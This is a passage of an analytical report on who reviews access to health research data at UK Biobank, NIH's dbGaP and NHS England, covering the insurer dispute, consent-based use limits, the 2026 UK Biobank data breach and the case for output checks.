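
### From stated hypotheses to open exploration

UK Biobank was cautious when it opened to researchers in 2012. Applicants completed a preliminary form and then a main one, and paid for each. They had to state a well-defined question, name the exposures and illnesses they would study, and justify the data they wanted. A team studying a disease of women might receive only women's records.

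In 2016 and 2017, as UK Biobank produced data on participants' genetic variants, the Access Committee agreed to accept exploratory projects. One common kind, a genome-wide association study, searches the whole genome for variants that are more frequent in people with a given disease. Researchers do not guess in advance which variants matter, so requiring a specific hypothesis would have excluded much of the work the data were most useful for. International applications rose substantially after the change, especially from the United States. By 2019, about a third of research groups were requesting the entire core dataset.

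The 2022 procedures still limit how broad an application can be: "An application to study anything about everything will not be successful." An application must have a definable scope, but it does not need a hypothesis.

The change made good scientific sense, but it weakened one part of the review. When applicants had to tie each item of data to a question, a reviewer could ask whether a heart study needed mental health records. If a project's purpose is to explore, almost any item might prove relevant. Reviewing the purpose can then keep out projects unrelated to health, but it does little to limit how much data an approved project receives.

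UK Biobank later relied more on controlling where researchers analysed the data. Its staff expected the full genome sequences to total about 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes), far too much to send out, so it commissioned an online analysis platform and opened it to all approved researchers in September 2021. Researchers could still download most other data. UK Biobank says the platform became the default for all data in mid-2024. Some researchers who work with medical images objected that it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created an exemption process. The platform did not prevent the 2026 breach. UK Biobank then stopped taking new applications, aiming to reopen late in the year.

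### The dispute over insurers

In November 2023 Shanti Das reported in the Observer that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to its data several times between 2020 and 2023 (*Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*). One was ReMark International, a consultancy that underwrites a million life insurance policies a year. It wanted to use hospital records and smartwatch data to develop an algorithm to predict disease and death. Another was Lydia.ai, a Canadian technology company that planned to give people "personalised and predictive health scores".

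From 2002, when UK Biobank was announced, until February 2006, it told the public that insurers would not get individual results, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data". The leaflets and consent forms that volunteers later received allowed private companies to use anonymised data for health-related research, but did not mention insurers or correct the earlier promise.

UK Biobank replied that the promise predated recruitment and no longer applied, because volunteers had received revised information when they enrolled. It said its later assurances about insurers referred only to identifiable information. Its chief scientist, Naomi Allen, said staff had followed the charity's processes in every case and that the people given data were genuine researchers studying what affects health and longevity. Das found no suggestion that insurers had used the data to make decisions about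 individual policies.

The reply is reasonable given the wording of the consent form, but a volunteer who had read the earlier promise had no particular reason to think it had lapsed. Separately, Metcalf and Sadowski argue in *Asserting the public interest in health data* (2024) that the research was not in the public interest. They write that insurers study populations to find new categories of risk, and can then charge people in those categories more or refuse to cover them. Removing names from the data does not prevent this, and the people who lose out may never have joined UK Biobank.

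Metcalf and Sadowski do not show that these projects led to such harm. Better prediction of disease could also help doctors, which might offset any harm. Their strongest evidence is UK Biobank's past guidance on tobacco companies, where it said it was "virtually impossible" that an application from that industry would meet its requirements. UK Biobank had thus accepted that a health project could fail the public interest test because of who was behind it and what they stood to gain. In the insurers' case, however, it defended the projects by saying that the researchers were genuine and the subject was health.

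In January 2025, 14 months after the Observer's report, the Access Committee decided that UK Biobank would no longer approve applications from insurance companies. It had first heard from the Participant Advisory Group and the Ethics Advisory Committee. UK Biobank's *Participant newsletter 2024/25* said the charity had previously treated insurers like other applicants because they might do valid health research. medConfidential's *Annex 4* complains that the charity disclosed the change only in that newsletter, though the newsletter did direct readers to the charity's website for more.

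A committee of the board corrected the policy once it had asked for participants' views, despite the charity's long-standing commitment to treat all applicants alike. But it acted after a newspaper had exposed the problem, when UK Biobank had already released the data. Whether the new rule would stop similar applicants depends on how staff define an insurance company, since ReMark is a consultancy and Lydia.ai is a technology company.

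### What UK Biobank publishes about projects

UK Biobank publishes an entry for each approved project on its website, with the title, date, institution, lead researcher and a plain-language summary. Applicants write the summary, and UK Biobank tells them to indicate whether their findings may be controversial. UK Biobank also lists the resulting publications.

The entries do not show which data a project received, or whether researchers worked on the platform, downloaded files or received biological samples. When Das asked what the insurance-sector companies had received, UK Biobank declined to say. medConfidential looked up one listed applicant and found an AI company with two employees, registered at a house in California, whose website offered services to industries including finance, insurance, and oil and gas. The public entry did not show whether UK Biobank had sent medical records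 to that address. These details do not prove the project was improper, since a small company can do sound research.

According to medConfidential, UK Biobank approved projects from July 2024 until some time in mid-2025 without adding them to the list on its website. The committee's minutes go to the board, and the terms of reference do not require UK Biobank to publish them. In 2011 UK Biobank also undertook to highlight contentious or ethically challenging uses on its website, so that participants and the public could comment on them. The communication section of the 2022 procedures contains no such undertaking.

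## dbGaP: government staff who check requests against participants' consent

NIH's committees for dbGaP mainly decide whether the proposed research fits what participants agreed to. Unlike staff at UK Biobank and NHS England, they have no test of public benefit.

The reason is largely where dbGaP gets its data. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the part of NIH that runs the database, uses it to collect studies from NIH-funded researchers, according to NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026). Anyone can read a study's summary, but access is controlled for the records of individual participants, which link their genetic data to their traits and diseases. UK Biobank recruited its own volunteers for one project, whereas the people in dbGaP joined many separate studies and signed different consent forms. Some agreed to any research, and others only to research on the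 disease they had.

### One judgement, made in advance

The institution that submits a study writes a data use limitation based on the participants' consent form and certifies to NIH which uses are appropriate. NIH's *Points to Consider in Developing Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2015) advises researchers to consult their ethics board about the limitation. Participants who agreed to the same limitation form a consent group, and NIH approves access one group at a time, according to NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009). A study that changed its consent form halfway through may have several groups, and a researcher who wants data from every participant must get approval for each group.

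Institutions choose from four categories, which the table describes using the 2015 guidance and NIH's *Standard Data Use Limitations*.

| Category | What researchers may study | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| General Research Use | Anything, including intelligence, personality and ancestry | Use the data for purposes other than research |
| Health/Medical/Biomedical | Any disease or health condition | Study traits or ancestry with no clear link to disease |
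| Disease-specific | The named disease and, if the institution adds them, related conditions | Study unrelated diseases |
| Other | Whatever the institution's own wording allows | Whatever that wording rules out |

The institution can add conditions, such as excluding companies, requiring applicants to publish their results, or requiring approval from the applicant's own ethics board.

The case for such a narrow question is that the submitting institution has already made the difficult judgement. It has the consent form and an ethics board that can interpret it, whereas a government reviewer who opens a request ten years later knows much less about what participants expected. Once the institution has set the limitation, the hundredth request takes little more thought than the first, and two committees that read the same limitation should reach the same answer. Applicants can also read it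 before they apply and rule out datasets that don't fit. In 2017 NCBI put the average committee review at two weeks. The narrow question also gives reviewers less scope to favour research they like, which is an advantage when they work for the government.

Every approval depends on the institution getting the data use limitation right, which can be hard when consent forms are old. Some forms addressed the future use of samples but not of data. For these studies, NIH's *Points to Consider in Drafting Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2011) advises the institution to consider what a reasonable person signing the form would have understood. NIH adds that some people worry more about their samples, fearing cloning for example, while others worry more about data, which, unlike samples, never run out. The institution therefore has to guess what participants thought they were agreeing to.

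A broad limitation can also permit research that some participants would dislike. NIH acknowledges that members of groups that have suffered discrimination may object to ancestry studies, but General Research Use allows such studies. Anyone who objects would need to persuade the institution to narrow the limitation, or NIH to treat the project as harmful.

When a limitation is vague, the committee has to interpret it. NIH's example of a bad limitation allows only "genetic studies of schizophrenia and related conditions", which leaves the committee to decide which conditions are related. NIH's improved version lists some, including bipolar disorder and substance abuse. Even careful wording leaves hard cases. Data limited to health research can be used to study learning disorders but not intelligence, and NIH admits that the line between the two can be "murky".

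### From application to renewal

The applicant, who must be a senior investigator, selects consent groups from a list and ticks a box to confirm that the project fits each limitation. The research use statement is limited to 2,000 characters. Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), it must cover the project's objectives, design and analysis plan, and explain how the research fits the limitation. A dbGaP reviewer needs little more than this because the main task is to compare the short statement with the limitation, which is also short.

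The system then automatically sends the request to the applicant's institutional signing official, who usually works in the office that handles research grants. The official does not assess the science. By approving the request, the official assures NIH that the institution has followed the law and its own policies, that any required ethics approval is in place, and that the relevant departments, such as those responsible for information technology and human subjects research, have reviewed the parts of NIH's policy that concern them.

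NIH's 2025 guidebook adds that the official must attest that the applicant works at the institution and is senior enough to apply. Nobody may fill two roles on the same request, and NIH's repositories must reject applicants and officials who use personal email addresses. These checks matter because committee members can't easily find out for themselves who works at an applicant's laboratory. The signature also usefully gives NIH an organisation to hold responsible if something goes wrong. However, it is a weak form of independent review because the signing official works for the institution that wants the data.

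After the official signs the request, the system forwards it to the committee responsible for each dataset, so a single project may go to several committees. Each committee's members vote, but the two NIH charges described below do not set the majority needed for approval.

The Data Use Certification Agreement takes effect on approval, and an addendum lists the limitation on each dataset. The permission covers one project at one institution. A collaborator at another university must submit a separate request with the same title and research use statement, and an investigator who changes jobs must close the project and apply again from the new institution. Companies and universities may develop commercial products from what they learn, though NIH urges them not to claim intellectual property derived directly from the data.

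Under the guidebook, the yearly renewal includes rechecking the identities of the investigator and the signing official, and reporting any intellectual property that came from the research. An investigator who neither renews nor closes a project may lose access to every dataset they hold, and NIH may suspend them and their collaborators from making new requests.

### A diabetes dataset and a general method

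Suppose a statistician with no particular interest in diabetes wants to build software that detects when two genetic variants act together to cause disease. The software would work for any disease, but the best data for developing it come from a consent group limited to uses related to type 1 diabetes.

A reviewer would probably approve the request. Under the 2011 guidance, NIH committees generally let qualified investigators develop methods and software even where the limitation names a single disease. NIH reasons that such work can be expected to advance understanding of that disease, although it will presumably be useful for others too. NIH settled on this position after consulting a working group of its director's advisory committee. An institution that wants to keep its data out of methods research has to say so in the limitation.

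The newer standard form makes the answer less certain. An institution can tick an optional box marked "Methods" to state that permitted use "includes methods development research". If the box is ticked, the reviewer can easily approve the statistician's request. If it is blank, the reviewer could follow the 2011 guidance and approve anyway, or could refuse, reasoning that the box would be pointless if committees always allowed methods work. NIMH Genetics, a repository for mental health research, treats the equivalent option as broadening the permitted use. For data restricted to a disorder and related disorders, it allows methods development only with sufficient evidence that the method will further mental health research.

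A reviewer who finds the box blank should return the request and ask the statistician to explain how the software would help people who study diabetes. If the explanation is credible, the 2011 guidance supports approval. The reviewer would not ask whether the software is needed or whether a better program already exists.

Small changes to the request would change the ruling. If the statistician also planned to look for variants linked to depression, that part would fall outside the limitation unless the institution had listed depression as a related condition. If the statistician worked for a company and the institution had restricted the data to non-profit organisations, the committee would have to refuse. If the software were a generative AI model, the statistician could build it but not share it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools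 and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing such models, or their parameters, after training them on genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories.

In this example the funder, NIH, made a value judgement, which fits poorly with the idea that the submitting institution makes that judgement once and committees only apply it. Participants who agreed only to diabetes research might reasonably feel that a tool for every disease goes beyond their consent. They might also be happy with it, since nobody would be studying their other illnesses. Where the institution left the question open, NIH answered it with a general rule in favour of use, which still gives applicants a predictable answer.

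### Who sits on the committees

NIH's *Charge and Roster Data Access Committees (DACs)* (2008) reserves membership for senior federal employees with expertise in science, bioethics and research on human subjects. Committees may invite nonvoting consultants from inside or outside the government. The charge does not provide for a lay member.

NIH consists of institutes and centres that each fund a different area of medicine, and its committees follow that structure. Some serve a single institute, such as the one at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which has ten members, according to NIAID's *Data Access Committee*. The acting director of the institute's data science office chairs it, a data scientist from the same office is co-chair, and the other eight come from elsewhere in the institute, including its research divisions.

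Other committees cover several institutes or one large project. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* cites a joint committee for addiction, ageing and mental health, which serves four institutes with similar research goals. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a programme that produced genetic data on tumours, had its own committee. In 2008 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) alone had three committees, two of them for specific projects.

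NIH also created a central committee for General Research Use datasets, which are the easiest to handle in one place because their use limitation leaves little to interpret. Under NIH's *Charge to the Central Data Access Committee*, members come from the other committees and serve for a year at a time. Four members make a quorum, and NIH policy staff distribute the requests and run the voting system. The charge calls for members from at least seven institutes or centres. The attached roster lists seven people, all NIH staff, but two are from the National Cancer Institute, so it represents only six. The charge again includes no lay seat, but the committee can bring in outside experts when needed.

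NIH's *GWAS Oversight Structure*, a chart of the early arrangements for genome-wide association studies, shows "public representatives" on the body that advised NIH's director on policy. Federal employees chaired the access committees. Members of the public could therefore influence the rules but had no vote on how a committee applied them to a project.

### Independent of the researchers but not of NIH

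None of the voting members is independent of the data holder, but they are usually independent of the researchers who collected the data. This avoids the conflict of interest that Shabani and colleagues warned about. A professor who has spent years recruiting patients may not want a rival to publish first, but at dbGaP the professor does not vote on the rival's request.

The one way around this is for an institution to add a condition called "Collaboration required", which makes applicants provide a letter of collaboration with the study's lead investigators. Those investigators can then block a request by declining to collaborate. The condition may be justified where participants joined on the understanding that a team they trusted would stay involved, but it gives data producers back much of the control that the committee structure takes away.

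The committees are not independent of NIH, which pays for many of the studies, expects researchers to share the data, runs the database and employs everyone who votes. At NHGRI, the chair of the access committee also co-chairs the group that implements the institute's data sharing policies, and works in the division that runs the institute's external funding operations. Committees also review requests from NIH employees, so members may be judging their colleagues' requests.

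A funder in this position has more reason to approve requests than to refuse them, because wider use makes its spending look worthwhile. Shabani and colleagues worried about the opposite bias. The narrow question limits the damage a bias toward approval could do, since "type 1 diabetes" is harder to interpret loosely than a phrase such as "in the public interest". An outside member might seldom change the result on routine requests.

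The argument is weaker when decisions rest on broader grounds than consent. NIH lets committees ask for more information if they fear that a project could stigmatise a group. Under the version of the Data Use Certification that took effect in January 2025, NIH may refuse harmful projects and may also reject a request or terminate research "for any reason at NIH's discretion". The corresponding section of the previous agreement did not give NIH that discretion. A committee of federal employees is badly placed to resist if its own agency uses this power unwisely, and nobody outside the government has a vote.

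### Security and country rules from above

The committees have never written the main rules they apply. At first, their chairs belonged to a steering committee, whose membership appears in NIH's *Participant Protection and Data Management Steering Committee*. NIH's *Charge to the Senior Oversight Committee (SOC)* placed a senior group above it to manage the policy across NIH and advise the director. A Data Science Policy Council later took on this kind of oversight. NIH's *Revised DSPC Charge* (2021) lets the director appoint the council's additional members, who include heads of institutes and senior staff responsible for large data collections.

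Changes since the start of 2025 have moved more of the important decisions up to this level. From 25 January 2025, applicants had to attest that the computer systems holding their data met NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard for sensitive information outside federal systems. NIH says applicants abroad who cannot do so may attest to an equivalent international standard. COGR, an association of research institutions, said the requirement was much stricter than the earlier guidance and the costs were substantial, particularly for universities that did not already have a suitable secure system. A dbGaP committee cannot waive the standard, even for a small university with a good project.

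On 2 April 2025 the NIH director's office published *Implementation Update* (2025), which prohibited access by institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela starting two days later, on 4 April. The ban followed an executive order and a Justice Department rule on sensitive personal data. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported a spokesperson's statement that NIH was also ending projects already under way.

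This rule applies regardless of consent. The committee could not approve a request from a cancer researcher in Shanghai even if participants had agreed to exactly the proposed work and the researcher's hospital had excellent security. One reason to set such a rule centrally is that reviewers who read one research use statement at a time cannot assess what a foreign government might do with data from many projects. Another is that separate committees could easily reach different conclusions about the same country. The drawback is that the notice includes no procedure for exceptions, even for low-risk data or a collaboration that had run for years without trouble.

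In September 2025 NIH introduced standards for the committees themselves. Jacobs (2026) reports in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* that NIH supported more than 40 controlled-access data repositories, and that in 2021 an internal working group had found no standard approach to risk and little communication between the bodies that oversaw them. The new standards require each covered repository to use an NIH data access committee that follows standard NIH materials. Repositories must register the committee's charter, roster and contact person with NIH, but only internally. Outsiders may not know who sits on a committee unless its institute chooses to publish the roster, as NIAID does.

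The standards also entrench review by government staff. NIH's notice (2025) defines a covered repository partly as one that uses federal employees to review requests and authorise access, or that relies on a partner that does. NIH had planned to apply the access rules from 1 November 2025 and the rest from 25 February 2026. According to Jacobs in April 2026, the dates had moved to 27 January for access, 1 April for data submission and security, and the autumn for transparency.

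A further proposal would affect the limitations the committees rely on. In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy listing the types of human data that need controlled access, along with proposed changes to its genomic data policy (NIH, 2025). Under the proposal, individual institutes could no longer widen the scope of the genomic policy through their own programmes. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

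One proposed change would let institutions choose who reviews the certification they give when they submit data. At present the reviewer must be an ethics board, a privacy board or an equivalent body. NIH would also allow another body, or a single person, with the necessary technical and legal competence. This could speed up submissions, and a specialist in consent might do better than a busy board. But a mistake at that stage is serious at dbGaP, because a committee that later checks a request against the data use limitation will usually assume that the limitation is right.

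## Whether approval before access prevents misuse

NHS England, UK Biobank and NIH all put most of their effort into deciding who should get data. On the fourth view, what the data holder does after access is granted protects participants more. A committee reviewing a plan cannot know who will be using the data two years later or whether a copy will stay on somebody's laptop after the project ends. Inoue and Viberg Johansson, writing in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in September 2026, would therefore keep prior review but also have the data holder collect reports on use, log what users do, control the release of results and suspend access while it investigates a problem. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on problems found in the logs.

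In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute recommends platforms such as OpenSAFELY, which send researchers' code to the data instead of sending data to researchers.

Both responded to an April 2026 breach at UK Biobank. The breach is the best test of their view because the data came from projects that had passed review.

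### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace where people sell to one another. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, according to the June report of the Oversight Committee that UK Biobank's board set up to investigate. Most sellers were offering help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three sellers appeared to have records of individual participants, and staff traced each of their listings to approved projects.

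The listing in the original tip described records on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller's screenshots led them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and advertised them. Tongji Hospital, the source of another listing, said that an unregistered temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

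The remaining listing included a screenshot with participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and reported that it was not the one the Beijing project had received. UK Biobank then matched the dataset to a different approved project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June nobody had explained how the Beijing codes came to be in the advertisement.

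UK Biobank could not verify what the hospitals told it. The accounts of borrowed logins are plausible, but a hospital has an obvious reason to blame a student or a temporary worker. The Oversight Committee also did not know the sellers' motives or who they were working for.

Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract in the Tongji case, so at least that seller could supply data. UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals. It also banned the two hospitals in the unexplained case, but may reconsider those bans. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, began looking into whether a third party had committed a crime.

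The full board did not hear about the breach until a week after the tip. Most participants could first learn of it on 23 April, when a minister told Parliament, and UK Biobank sent its emails and letters between 28 April and 7 May. Finding out from the news upset participants most. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed. Earlier press coverage of access by Chinese researchers had led to 166 withdrawals, and coverage of the insurers to 31. The small number of withdrawals is a poor measure of how participants felt, because someone can be angry about a breach and still want the research to continue. Withdrawing also does not remove copies that other people already have.

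### How the data left the platform

Since mid-2024, UK Biobank's platform had blocked researchers from downloading the data files it supplied. But researchers have to take their results away to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. A user could alter a table of participants' records, save it as a new file and download it as if it were a result. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but no technical control prevented it. UK Biobank believes that all three datasets left this way.

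An output check, also called an airlock, is meant to close this gap. Staff or software inspect each file before it leaves the platform and hold back any that contain individual records. Genomics England, which runs a national library of patients' genomes, already has one. Genomics England's *airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research* reports that research that went through the check has produced more than 400 journal papers. When the airlock team rejects a file, they advise the researcher how to rework it.

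UK Biobank knew that it lacked such a check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until it had one. The condition did not cover hospital diagnoses and questionnaire answers, which remained available.

UK Biobank had spent much of 2025 specifying an automated system to check files, because it estimated that checking every file by hand would take 80 or more full-time staff. That is a good reason to automate, but a weaker reason to have no check in the meantime. Checking only the largest or most unusual files would presumably have taken fewer people, and after the breach UK Biobank decided to start with a limited manual check.

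UK Biobank's systems for detecting misuse also failed. The company that runs the platform checked for suspicious downloads after they had happened, and another contractor searched the internet and the dark web for leaked data. Neither alerted UK Biobank to the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the Oversight Committee thought UK Biobank might never have found out about them without the tip.

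### Copies outside the platform

An output check can do nothing about data that researchers downloaded years ago. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download participants' records. The Oversight Committee gave approximate figures for the institutions involved:

- 1,500 had permission to download data before the platform became the default.
- 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted the data after their agreements ended.
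- 200 had exemptions that let them keep downloading after the change, in most cases until the end of 2026.

An unknown number of others may have taken data off the platform against the rules. About 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026, and the last should finish by April 2027.

Deletion confirmations do not reliably show whether institutions have deleted the data, because an institution may delete it and forget the paperwork, or confirm deletion after missing a copy. UK Biobank has the right to audit recipients but relied heavily on their annual declarations of compliance. The Oversight Committee called these declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, which overstates what they do, since institutions complete them only once a year and report on their own conduct.

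Most of the accidental exposures also come from old downloads. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and researchers who store the code alongside the data can upload both by mistake to public sites such as GitHub. The file of hospital diagnoses that the Guardian found shows how large such a mistake can be. UK Biobank asks for exposed data to be removed, but others may already have copied them. Rocher counts hundreds of public leaks in the past year and points out that auditing the institutions cannot recover those files.

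UK Biobank has responded by keeping participants' data on its platform, so that researchers who publish code have no local copy of the data to publish with it. This should work for new projects if the output check catches any participant data that researchers try to take off the platform. For old projects, it depends on finding and deleting the copies that already exist outside it.

### New controls and a delayed reopening

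Four of the Oversight Committee's nine recommendations directly concern access. UK Biobank should review all its access procedures, including whether to punish researchers more severely. It should also set up a security team to look for misuse, remove downloaded copies where possible and audit the results, and prevent any further export of individual records. The committee did not propose moving access decisions outside the charity, although the review will cover how UK Biobank oversees applications. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, calls for independent oversight and accreditation in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*.

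UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and at first told researchers to expect it back in early May. Its chief executive later announced a phased return from September (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Researchers would be able to analyse data but not download results until the manual check was ready later in the year. Collins hoped to have an automated check by early 2027, though the timetable in the June report puts its completion between April and June that year. Institutions would have to show that they had deleted data from finished projects before their researchers could return. Anyone who posted participants' data with their code would face sanctions.

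The platform did not reopen in September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* had set two further conditions. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that a cybersecurity firm had given its assurance but that the government and the health data bodies had not yet given their approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening but gives no date for researchers to regain access.

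The UK government had meanwhile published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) on 2 July, as guidance for the holders of human genomic data that it funds. It covers how they should decide on requests, how researchers should then get access, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) highlights secure data environments and controls on international access as safeguards. The guidance therefore treats the decision and the later controls as parts of one system, much as Inoue and Viberg Johansson do.

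### NIH's list of 38 incidents

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* lists 38 incidents between 2007 and July 2018. By then NIH had approved 42,292 requests, or about 1,100 for every known incident. The table groups the incidents by cause.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in submitting data | 7 | A study included 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing, and 64 users downloaded it |
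| Errors in NIH's software or files | 8 | A bug recorded a committee's refusal as an approval |
| Mistakes in a committee's review | 4 | A committee approved a request that conflicted with the data use limitation |
| Research outside the approved project | 7 | A researcher posted the results of unapproved work online |
| Users sharing, moving or storing data wrongly | 6 | A researcher put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them |
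| Weak security at a user's institution | 1 | The user found the weakness before anyone exploited it |
| Results made public too early, or a wrong embargo date | 5 | A researcher published before the date set for the dataset |

Only four of the 38 were mistakes that a committee could have avoided by reading the request more carefully. Besides the example in the table, one committee approved a request that named no IT director, and another did not establish whether an applicant who had helped run the original study could identify its participants. In the fourth case, NIH says only that a committee approved a request inadvertently. The committees responsible added checks to their reviews.

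Errors in data submission and in NIH's own systems caused 15 of the incidents, and better review of applicants would have prevented none of them. In two of these incidents, NIH swapped the labels on a dataset open to general research and one restricted to non-profit use.

NIH usually suspended researchers for three months if they went beyond their approved project, or for six if the work also broke the data use limitation. One researcher who noticed and reported the mistake got the same three months as others whose entries mention no such report. NIH may have had reasons for treating them alike, but a system that depends on people reporting their own mistakes should probably treat them more leniently when they do.

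The list supports the fourth view less strongly than the count suggests. A request that a committee refuses cannot lead to misuse, so the list omits the incidents that committees prevented. It also omits any misuse that NIH never discovered, which could be substantial because users could download the data and work where NIH couldn't see them.

### What a committee could have caught

No reviewer could have learned from the hospitals' applications that a registered researcher would let someone else use an account. Better identity checks on applicants would not have helped either, because the registered researchers were apparently genuine. UK Biobank had introduced a second proof of identity at login, which makes a stolen password less useful, but a researcher willing to share a password can share the second proof too. Reviewers could not have foreseen the GitHub exposures from applications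 either, because researchers uploaded participants' records by accident.

A reviewer could, however, have limited the damage by approving fewer items of data, so that a thief with access to the project had less to steal. But doing this on every project would hamper exploratory research, a large sacrifice to guard against the few that are misused.

Reviewers could also have checked how institutions had treated data they already had. If an institution has not confirmed that it deleted the data from its last project, reviewers have a reason to delay its next one. UK Biobank now intends to check this before letting researchers back, and it could have done so earlier without new technology.

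The biggest missed opportunity was in the conditions of access. NHS England and the government withheld GP records without needing to predict who would misuse them. A committee with the authority to judge the platform as well as the project could likewise have withheld all individual records until the platform had an output check. At UK Biobank, others in the charity were responsible for the platform's safety.

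### What an output check cannot judge

An output check also has limits. UK Biobank says the breach should no longer be possible once a check is in place, which is reasonable for large tables of records. But the check would not stop an unregistered person from using a colleague's account to look at data on the platform, or from photographing a screen. AI models are also harder to check than tables. The Oversight Committee saw a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, but an inspector who opens a file of model weights sees only numbers that look nothing like patient records.

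A file can contain no personal records and still come from research that participants would object to. Suppose an insurer uses the platform to develop a formula that predicts early death. The formula contains nobody's diagnosis, so it could pass an output check, but Metcalf and Sadowski's objection to insurers' research would still apply. Addressing that objection requires someone to judge the purpose of the research, preferably before it starts.

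Controlling use after access is granted also requires a record of what the researcher was permitted to do. NIH could compare each project with its approved statement, which is how it identified seven that went beyond what was approved. UK Biobank likewise compares published papers with the approved project, and checks that the authors include its registered researchers. If no one approved a purpose beforehand, reviewers can use a log to see that someone ran an analysis, but not to judge whether it should have been run.

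Our Future Health uses both kinds of control. The programme explains in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* that its access board reviews every project for public good and that an airlock covers what leaves its platform. Using both is better than using either alone, because the board and the airlock guard against different things.

### The cost of tighter control

Professor John Danesh, a member of UK Biobank's Access Committee, supports the Oversight Committee's recommendations but warns in the Science Media Centre's collection that unwarranted restrictions delay discoveries, and that this harm is rarely visible. Some of it was easy to see when the platform closed. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them that access had stopped, and it ended analyses that were still running. Some researchers feared missing deadlines for theses and funded projects. The charity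 promised to extend every project by six months, but it also stopped adding new data and, in *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), put the next release in the first half of 2027.

Much of this delay came from adding a safeguard in an emergency. Genomics England's researchers publish regularly with an output check in place, so the months of closure are not a fair estimate of how much such a check hinders research in normal use. That depends on how quickly staff or software can clear each file, and on whether the platform can support the work at all.

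The platform may not suit some researchers. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, argues in the same collection that people developing new ways to analyse scans need to work directly on the images, with models that can take months to build and run. Thomas says this is not feasible on the platform and that the work will stop without an exemption. Thomas acknowledges having an interest in the outcome as an imaging researcher. But every exemption creates another copy of the data that UK Biobank has to trust someone to protect and delete.

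Inoue and Viberg Johansson warn that researchers who find a secure system too cumbersome may store data locally or share files informally. UK Biobank will have to watch for this while its manual check has limited capacity, because researchers returning after months without access will have a backlog of results to export.

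## Who should have the last word, and what lay members add

Somebody has to decide whether a platform is safe enough and who may use it. At UK Biobank, the charity made both decisions. Outsiders could take over some of this work, but a committee with an outside chair may still depend on the data holder for its members, paperwork and rules. The table compares the three arrangements on aspects of independence that an outsider can check.

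| | AGD (NHS England) | Access Committee (UK Biobank) | dbGaP committees (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where members come from | Open recruitment for independent members, plus three seats for NHS England's own officers | The board appoints at least two directors and up to four external members | Senior federal employees only |
| Who prepares the cases | NHS England's data access staff | UK Biobank's Access Team and scientists | NIH staff and an automatic system |
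| Which requests the committee sees | Those that staff refer, plus samples of past approvals | Requests for samples or contact with participants, and others that staff refer | All of them |
| Who sets the terms of reference | NHS England, after consulting the Department and the National Data Guardian | UK Biobank | NIH |
| Whether the holder's own people take part in decisions | Yes, as a minority | Yes, and two directors are enough for a meeting | Yes, and nobody else votes |
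| Whether the holder can overrule a refusal | Yes, because AGD only advises | Yes, because the full board can rehear the case | The committee's decision settles the request, but NIH can also reject or end projects at its discretion |

Pay creates a further tie, because NHS England pays even AGD's independent members.

AGD is the only one of the three guaranteed to have a majority of outsiders, but it is also the only one without the power to make decisions. The NIH committees have that power, but everyone who uses it works for the data holder.

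A committee's influence depends partly on which cases it sees. Staff at NHS England and UK Biobank approve many requests themselves, so even a fully independent committee would have no influence over most of them unless it also checked a sample. Its influence also depends on who controls its rules. AGD, for example, waited 14 months for agreed terms of reference.

### An outside committee that decides

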